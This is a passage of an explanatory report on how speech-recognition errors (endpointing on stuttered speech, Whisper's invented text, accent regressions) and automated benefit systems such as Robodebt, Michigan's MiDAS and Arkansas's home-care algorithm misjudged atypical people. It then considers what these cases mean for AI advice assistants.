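A voice assistant also has to decide when someone has finished speaking. Software called an endpointer estimates how likely this is from the length of the silence and the words so far, and stops listening once the estimate passes a threshold. Apple's setting cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. When Lea and colleagues tried it on 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off an average of 23.8% of their utterances, and more than half for seven of them. People who stutter often have blocks, in which no sound comes out for a while, and the endpointer mistakes these for the end of the sentence.

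A truncated message can still make sense. If a caller says "I can work, but only sitting down" and the assistant stops listening after "work", it receives a complete but misleading statement. The caller may realise that the assistant interrupted, but the assistant has no sign that anything is missing.

Raising the threshold fixes most of this but lengthens the wait. The researchers set three higher thresholds based on recordings of other people who stutter.

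| Threshold based on | Utterances cut off | Median delay after speaking |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| People with a mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| People with a moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| People with a severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

Three seconds of silence after every sentence would annoy most callers, so a single setting for everyone is a poor choice. An assistant could offer a slower mode at the start of the call, or let callers press a key when they finish speaking. In the team's survey of 61 people who stutter, some who had a hold-to-speak button on their phones said it made them feel less rushed. These tests are several years old, and newer endpointers may behave differently.

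### Disagreement about the right transcript

When someone stutters, the correct reference transcript depends on what it will be used for. If a person says "you're you're you're a bully", a speech therapist needs every repetition, while a benefits assistant needs only "you're a bully". Toyin and colleagues scored 11 models against both kinds of transcript. One NVIDIA model ranked first on the exact words, with a word error rate (WER) of 17.2%, but fifth on the intended message, with 27.4%. Another NVIDIA model, Canary-1B-v2, ranked first on the intended message, with 13.9%.

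The choice of reference also affects how badly recognition seems to fail people who stutter. In Lea's study, deleting repeated words and fillers from the transcripts reduced average WER from 25.4% to 18.1%, so more than a quarter of the measured error came from words that would probably not have misled an assistant. Also adjusting the recogniser to make it less likely to output extra words reduced WER to 9.9%.

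When speech recognition is used for advice, transcripts should be judged against the speaker's intended message. But a model that cleans up speech may also change its meaning. Canary-1B-v2, the best model by this standard, transcribed a stuttered "I had therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

### Words that nobody said

The clearest silent failure in speech recognition is a transcript with a fluent sentence that the speaker never said. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. About 40% came from people with aphasia, a difficulty with using language that often follows a stroke, and the rest from a comparison group. Whisper added text that nobody had said in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts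 about a person. After a man said that his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added that someone had "quite a handicap".

The team found these cases by transcribing every recording twice and checking the differences by hand. When one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added a description of softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added an egg wash. The method misses invented text that is the same in both transcripts, so the true rate was probably higher.

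Invented text was more common for people whose speech contained more silence, which is typical of aphasia. The recordings of people with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the comparison group. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the part of Whisper that writes the text works like a language model guided by sound, so when the sound contains little or no speech, it writes what people commonly say. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of background noise from an empty room.

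Whisper remains widely used. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million monthly downloads of Whisper large-v3, eight times as many as its nearest open rival. Fortune (2024) reported that developers had built Whisper into call centres and voice assistants.

Speech recognition systems can also insert words for reasons other than silence. Ginjala and colleagues found that the largest version of Whisper added many words when transcribing people with Indian accents, even though they were reading prepared sentences.

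| Whisper version | WER, all speakers | WER, Indian accents | Added words per 100 spoken, Indian accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.6% | 17.6% | 3.2 |
| Medium | 12.6% | 13.2% | 1.5 |
| Large-v3 | 11.0% | 19.0% | 9.6 |

An operator that upgraded from the medium version to the large one would see average accuracy improve while speakers with Indian accents got much worse service. Large-v3 added only about one word per 100 for speakers with American accents, and none of the five models built on large language models added more than about three for those with Indian accents.

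Most of the added words would not have misled anyone. Of the 495 in the sample, 43% belonged to loops, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase, and 48% were small words such as "the". A simple program can detect a loop. The remaining 9%, about 46 words in 511 recordings, changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Errors of this kind are rare, but they are the hardest to notice.

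Standard tests can miss these failures because their makers usually cut recordings down to the parts with speech. Zolkepli searched two collections that both draw on YouTube. In the one cut to speech, 0.4% of clips produced obviously invented or looping text, compared with 55% in the one that kept the background noise. The rate for calls to a benefits office, which include pauses and household noise, is probably somewhere in between.

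### Stopping the inventions

Making a recogniser stay silent more often may also make it ignore real speech. Whisper estimates the chance that a clip contains no speech and discards its text if the estimate is high enough. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that Whisper large-v3 still produced text for 44% of environmental sounds such as rain. Their method adjusts the model's internal activity so that it recognises the absence of speech more often. Its strongest form cut the figure to 1.5% but rejected 9.7% of audiobook recordings during development. A milder form cut it to 8.4% and rejected 1.9% of the recordings.

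Audiobook readers speak clearly and fluently, so these rejection rates are a poor guide to how the model would handle a caller with aphasia or dysarthria, whose speech it might be even less likely to classify as speech. The researchers suggest keeping uncertain passages and flagging them for a person to check. For a phone assistant, that could mean asking the caller to repeat something or transferring the call.

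Training can reduce the trade-off. Zolkepli trained Whisper on clips without speech and on clips in which a computer-generated voice says phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". In the best version, the share of background-noise clips for which Whisper wrote words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and the share of phrases really present in a clip that it recognised rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, show that the model's internal activity also contains a usable warning sign of invented text. Acting on it reduced inventions on clips without speech from 87% to 27%.

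Only one of these fixes has evidence from people with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a retrained version of Whisper that invented no harmful text on the recordings where Koenecke's team had found such text, although it got stuck in a loop on 10 of them. This is a good sign, but the test covered only known failures, so it can't show whether the new version invents text on other recordings.

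### Why the assistant doesn't notice

An assistant that receives only text has no way to hear that the text is wrong. "I do live with my husband" is an ordinary sentence, and the assistant may know exactly which rule applies to it. Its confidence score describes how likely the answer is to be right for that sentence, whatever the caller actually said. Roughly,

chance of a right answer = chance that the transcript has the facts right × chance that the answer is right for the transcript.

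Suppose the assistant answers correctly 97% of the time when the transcript has the facts right. If transcripts have the facts right for 99% of typical callers, typical callers get a correct answer 96% of the time. If transcripts have the facts right for 80% of callers with a strong accent, callers with a strong accent get a correct answer 78% of the time. The assistant reports 97% confidence in both cases, so a rule that escalates calls below 95% confidence would escalate neither group.

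A garbled transcript such as "the tape, the repeat" is safer than a fluent but wrong one, because it gives the assistant a reason to ask what the caller meant. A recogniser with a strong language model may make fewer errors overall, but its errors are more likely to sound like something a person would say.

The recogniser could pass on a confidence score for each word, but *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that the scores of correctly and incorrectly recognised words overlapped. Methods based on the scores missed most errors or raised many false alarms, and highlighting doubtful words didn't help people correct transcripts more efficiently.

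It is unclear whether these scores fall enough for atypical speakers to serve as a warning. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do for people who stutter, since Lea's team removed many errors by making the recogniser less likely to accept low-confidence extra words. Whisper's invented text suggests otherwise, because its estimated probability that nobody was speaking was often too low to stop it from producing text.

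Even if the scores worked equally well for everyone, they would leave a large gap. Suppose they flag half of the words the system gets wrong and 10% of the words it gets right.

| Per 1,000 words | Speaker with 5% WER | Speaker with 30% WER |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words flagged | 25 | 150 |
| Wrong words missed | 25 | 150 |
| Right words flagged | 95 | 70 |
| All flags | 120 | 220 |

The second speaker has six times as many unnoticed errors but also nearly twice as many flags in total, so an assistant could learn more from the whole call than from any single word. If far more words than usual look doubtful, it could offer to transfer the caller before giving any advice.

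A simpler protection is to read the important facts back. If the assistant asks, "You live with your husband, is that right?", the caller can correct it. Callers usually can't tell whether an assistant has applied the right rule, but they know who they live with. Reading back every fact would make calls tedious, so it makes sense to confirm only those that could change the outcome. Spoken corrections have to pass through the same recogniser, so it also makes sense to accept a key press as a reply.

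### What carries over to advice

The sizes of these gaps in speech recognition don't predict the sizes of gaps in other tasks. If a recogniser makes twice as many errors for one group, we still don't know how often an assistant misjudges that group's benefit claims.

The setbacks after updates are more relevant. Whisper's largest version and the pruned recogniser both improved on average but got worse for one group. Such changes are fairly easy to detect in speech recognition, where output can be checked against a reference transcript. Operators of advice services have far fewer labels, so they are more likely to miss them. They should therefore compare error rates by group before switching to a new model, even if it is better on average.

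Ginjala's recordings are useful because everyone read the same sentences, which makes groups directly comparable. An advice service could adapt this method by writing 50 cases, having specialists agree on the right answers, and asking people from different groups to put each case to the assistant in their own words. The service could reuse the specialists' answers for every update until the rules changed. Participants shouldn't read from a script, because it would include facts that real users leave out.

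This would still not provide a reference answer for real users. A recording contains everything a listener needs to judge the transcript, but the right advice may depend on something the caller never said. Even so, recordings can improve an audit of a phone assistant. A reviewer who reads only "I do live with my husband" in the transcript will approve an answer that fits those words, even if the transcript is wrong, so reviewers need to start from the recording.

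## Automated eligibility decisions and the cases they misjudged

Checking whether an agency was right to refuse or cut a benefit is harder than checking a transcript against its recording, because someone has to gather payslips or medical notes and read the law. Often nobody does this until a court or an auditor insists. Several governments automated such decisions and later had to review them in bulk, so they have verdicts on tens of thousands of individual cases, which few assistants have. Most of these systems applied fixed rules that officials or contractors had written, rather than patterns learned from data.

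### Robodebt and the seasonal worker

In Australia, a person's social security payment depends on what they earn in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government ran an automated search for people who had under-reported their earnings, which became known as Robodebt. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and a later judgment in the same case describe how it worked:

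1. Take the person's income for a period from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights in that period.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight.
4. If the two differ, ask the person to explain.
5. If the person doesn't explain the difference, treat it as a debt and collect it.

Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She has no work for the other 13 fortnights, when she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight.

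| Per fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt comes to A$5,525. She reported her income correctly and the tax record is correct too, so the debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year.

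That assumption suits someone with a steady wage, but almost no benefit recipients with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's account of findings by Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the department's data for the official inquiry. He wrote in The Conversation that averaging also fits students badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People with uneven incomes were therefore common among the scheme's targets, and were unusual only compared with the steady earners the formula suited.

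The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures don't show how many of the people had been overpaid by a smaller amount, although about 13,000 of those who repaid too much apparently had been.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it ran for almost three more years. It stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, the month a class action began. The judge who approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, but the inquiry later brought out new evidence. Justice Beach wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia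 (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the lack of a legal basis "certainly became clear by 2017", and approved another A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants stand to receive a share, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a harsher result. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, often with no human involvement. Employers reported wages quarterly but people claimed benefits weekly, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $300 every week, including the seven weeks in which they claimed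 to have no work.

Honest reports could fail to match employers' figures for other reasons. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported her actual earnings for each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. She took a year and a half to clear her name.

Michigan eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The state's Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

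| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

The agency overturned 43,928 findings in total, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

A reversal meant that the agency could not support the accusation of fraud, but the person may still not have been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended to deceive anyone. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many didn't. The 70% may therefore include some people who really had worked while claiming benefits.

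Findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be wrong as fully automated ones. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and the ones it referred to staff may have been stronger to begin with. An error rate of 44% is also very poor for a process with human review.

Partway through its review, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. All other reasons together would have led to a reversal rate of only about 13%. The investigators had mostly repeated the program's mistake, probably because they worked from the same quarterly figures and followed the same policy. Another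 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, a step that a second review of the same file does not include.

Claimants sued in 2015. The state stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that August, and the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging. A $20 million settlement came after a wait of nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

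### Home-care hours in Arkansas

The Michigan and Australian formulas did what their designers intended. In Arkansas, the software also contained errors that its owners hadn't noticed.

The state pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited and decided how many hours each person needed. Then the state's Department of Human Services kept the nurse's questionnaire of more than 280 questions but gave the decision to an algorithm, which sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

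*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. Later litigation revealed that the company running the software had failed to account properly for cerebral palsy and diabetes. According to The Markup (2020), this reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

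The first sign of trouble came in a 2016 federal trial, when the founder of the grouping system and the department's software reached different results for the same client. According to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented the people affected, senior officials testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. A wrong result was also hard to recognise, because an allowance of 32 hours a week is ordinary and would give an official no reason to doubt it.

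The size of the harm is uncertain. A departmental check in May 2016 found that the new method had cut the hours of 47% of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people. Many of those cuts reflect a policy choice, because the department set the hours for each group. It admitted in court that it had lost the data behind those hours. Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of them. Legal Aid inferred from these cases that the most disabled people fared worst, which may be right, but people with the largest cuts are also the most likely to look for a lawyer.

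A state judge barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the Arkansas Department of Human Services hadn't given proper public notice of the change, according to the department. The courts did not rule on the coding error, which surfaced because the lawsuit forced people to examine the calculation. If the notice had been better drafted, the error might have stayed in place for years. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit over reduced and terminated care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

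Idaho had similar trouble with a tool that set home care budgets. Brown and colleagues report that a judge found the state had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative data set. The state had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs.

### Children who lost Medicaid with their parents

In spring 2023, US states resumed removing people from Medicaid after a three-year pandemic pause, and had to reassess 94 million people. Fortune (2023) described error-ridden reviews, confusing forms and phone queues lasting hours. One error was in the renewal software's logic.

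Before a state sends anyone a form, it has to check whether data it already holds, such as wage records, show that the person still qualifies. It must check each person separately, because children qualify at higher incomes than adults. Some states' systems instead checked the household as a whole.

Suppose a mother and her two children live on 160% of the federal poverty level, in a state where the income limit is 138% for adults and 210% for children. A correct check renews the children's insurance and sends the mother a form. The faulty check finds that one member of the household is over a limit, so it renews nobody's insurance and sends a form for all three. If the form goes to an old address or the mother assumes replying is pointless, the children lose insurance that the state already knew they qualified for.

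The fault affected only families in which some members passed the check and others did not. The software recorded these families' loss of cover as a failure to return paperwork.

The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services wrote to every state about the problem at the end of August 2023. Three weeks later it announced that about 30 states had the fault and that nearly half a million people, many of them children, would regain coverage. This was much faster than in the other three cases. The regulator knew which fault it was looking for, and states could check for it by inspecting their software, without waiting for families to complain.

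### What appeals reveal

People could contest the decisions in all of these programmes. Appeals ought to detect errors better than complaints do, but few people use them. Appeals had resolved 4,955, or about 7%, of the 67,739 MiDAS fraud findings that the agency later counted, even though most of the others turned out to be unsupportable.

Some people never learn that there is anything to appeal. A lawsuit alleged that MiDAS sent its questions to online accounts that claimants never checked, then made its findings without their replies (Associated Press, 2017). In Tennessee, a new eligibility system filled in an address where a mother of five had never lived and sent her paperwork there. Her family lost Medicaid for nearly two months, according to a class action that KFF Health News describes.

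In Arkansas, people who appealed within ten days could keep their previous hours of care until the hearing, but if they lost, they owed the state for the extra care. Someone who can't tell whether the calculation is wrong may not want to risk an appeal.

Appeals are also slow. Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The journalists Ross and Herman quote a hospital executive who said that patients likely to die within three months could face appeals lasting up to two and a half years against private Medicare plans.

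The share of appeals that succeed is therefore a poor guide to the share of decisions that are wrong. The relationship is

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u,

where a is the share of decisions that people appeal, r is the share of those that were wrong, and u is the share of the remaining decisions that were wrong. Appeals give an estimate of r but say nothing about u, which is the problem of selective labels again.

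The research organisation KFF analysed requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private version of public health insurance for older Americans. In 2023, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials and won at least a partial reversal in 81.7% of those appeals. If we count every reversal as an error, at least 9.6% of all denials were wrong. The true rate could be as high as 97.9%, because nobody examined the 88.3% of denials that were not appealed.

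nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Unlike the other systems here, it draws on past cases, from a database of six million patients, instead of applying written rules. A lawsuit claims that over 90% of appealed denials involving the tool were reversed, according to Techdirt's *'AI' Is Supercharging Our Broken Healthcare System's Worst Tendencies*. Here too, some accounts treated this as a 90% error rate, but the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out that the two are different. The tool may still misjudge unusual patients. Critics say it leaves out a patient's other illnesses, and a patient with a rare combination may have few close matches even among six million.

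MiDAS is a rare case in which we can compare appeals with a review of everything else. A state audit found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, which OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported as a "92% error rate". The later review reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Putting the two together gives

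0.07 × 92% + 0.93 × 70% = 72%.

Appeals overstated the error rate by about 20 percentage points, though stopping the program because of them would still have been right. The 20-point figure is approximate because the audit and the review may not cover exactly the same period.

In Arkansas, the bias was apparently in the opposite direction. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, at one point counted 196 people who had appealed, of whom nine had won. This 5% reversal rate more likely reflected the inability of claimants and hearing officers to see how the software calculated its results than the reliability of the system. An appeal tests the software only if someone involved can work out the right answer.

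Finally, an agency has to act on what it learns from appeals. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running. The department neither followed those rulings nor appealed against them, according to The Canberra Times's report on the inquiry's findings. An appeal would have moved the cases to a higher tier, where decisions were public. An agency can keep using a rule even if it loses every case, by refunding each person who wins.

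The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish important first-tier rulings. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Auditors can examine decisions that nobody contested, so their work could supply the missing value of u.

### The case for automation

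Agencies can reasonably argue that people make mistakes too. Two nurses may give the same person different hours because one is more generous or had a longer conversation. The Arkansas department said that federal officials had approved its home-care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. When a judge barred the algorithm, a federal official told the state that it still couldn't let nurses use their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Michigan's 44% reversal rate for cases with an investigator also shows that human involvement doesn't ensure correct decisions.

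To compare human assessors with software, an agency would need error rates for both on similar cases. Even if the rates were equal, software's errors would be more likely to affect the same people every year. Suppose 10,000 people have their needs assessed every year, and 5% of assessments are wrong. If different nurses make unrelated mistakes, about 25 people will get a wrong result two years running (0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000). If a program mishandles one medical condition, the same 500 people will get a wrong result every year, and asking for another assessment won't help them. The real difference is smaller because nurses can overlook the same things, but software removes much of the chance that the next assessor will notice a mistake.

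Automation also changes how many decisions an agency makes. MiDAS produced about five times as many fraud accusations as the system before it, according to a source that Brown and colleagues cite. At the same error rate, that would mean about five times as many people wrongly accused.

In the agencies' favour, a program's errors are easier to correct than nurses' errors once someone has found them. A state can change one line of code and rerun every affected case, whereas retraining hundreds of nurses takes years and works unevenly. But a state can apply an algorithm consistently without the algorithm being objective. Upturn's *Calculated Need* compared the algorithms that five US jurisdictions use to decide who needs the level of care that qualifies for home help, and found that they vary. It argues that these algorithms are political tools that states present as technical ones.

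### New checks in 2025 and 2026

States are still introducing such systems. In 2025 Nebraska adopted an assessment from interRAI, the organisation whose method Arkansas had used. It lowered the funding of nearly 600 disabled people, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. Meanwhile, 717 more people gained access to services as the state worked through an old backlog. Some of the cuts may be fair corrections of outdated assessments but, as in Arkansas, it may take a lawsuit to find out which were mistakes. Nicholas Bessey, a disabled Nebraskan, has sued to stop the state from using the process until it is objective and lawful, according to National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

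In a newer Michigan case, KFF Health News reports that the state denied Medicaid to a disabled woman with adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, who applied after losing her private insurance. An attorney who helped her blamed the denial on an IT error. According to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, an attorney at a disability rights group has been unable to get a meeting with state officials to learn what went wrong.

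These eligibility systems will soon have a harder task. A federal law from July 2025 gives most states until January 2027 to start requiring many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Some people are exempt, for example because of a serious medical condition. States are supposed to check the data they already hold before asking people for proof. WNYC notes that the software must correctly classify why each person is eligible, because that determines which rules apply to them.

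For seasonal workers, the outcome can depend on that classification. A person can meet the requirement by earning at least 80 times the federal minimum wage in a month, or $580. A seasonal worker can instead average their income over six months. Someone who earns $1,800 in each of two months and nothing in the next four averages $600 a month, so they pass. If they aren't recorded as seasonal, the software will find no income in a month without earnings and ask for proof. Averaging caused the false debts in Australia, but here it protects the same kind of worker if their category is recorded correctly.

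Arkansas planned a trial launch of its reporting system for July 2026, according to Arkansas Advocates for Children and Families' *What Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Could Mean for Arkansas Families*. The group warns that people with unstable hours or chronic illness may miss a step and lose coverage. The state's earlier attempt supports this concern, since more than 18,000 people lost Medicaid in 2018, and a survey by Sommers and colleagues (2019) found that over 95% of the people the policy targeted either already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

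States will be able to count the people they remove for not complying, but they won't know from that count how many were working or ill. To find out, a state could phone a random sample of those people, ideally before the cancellation takes effect.

### Where assistants differ

How MiDAS's errors arose is more informative about assistants than its 70% error rate. Its fraud findings came from a faulty rule that the agency applied to people it already suspected. An assistant answers everyone, and most of their questions are ordinary, so we shouldn't expect it to have the same error rate.

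Robodebt and MiDAS both lacked data on when a person had earned money and assumed the usual pattern. Similarly, the assistant that told a 62-year-old woman she earned too much for food assistance didn't have her age and assumed a typical one. In all three cases, the remedy is to ask the person for the missing fact and not to treat silence as confirmation. Michigan's investigators also show why it isn't enough to have staff approve an assistant's answers if they see only the information the assistant had.

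If the fruit picker mentions that she only worked until June, a language model can use that detail, but a formula with no input for it can't.

Tracing everyone an assistant has misled is much harder than tracing the people affected by a faulty fixed rule. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same inputs, so once someone had found the fault, Australia could identify about 433,000 people and Michigan could reopen 62,784 findings. An assistant's answers to the same question can vary, and the fact that made one of them wrong may be missing from the conversation. An operator can still search for people who were refused on a particular ground and contact them, but only if it kept the conversations and has a way to reach the users.

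The people in these cases also had a decision to challenge. They received a letter or their payments stopped, and eventually a lawyer could demand the reasoning. An assistant's "no" is not an official decision, so the woman who believes it has nothing to appeal and no class action to join. An agency could narrow this gap by having its assistant tell everyone it turns away that its answer is only advice, and offer to start an application immediately. If she accepts, an official has to review her age and income, and she can appeal a refusal.
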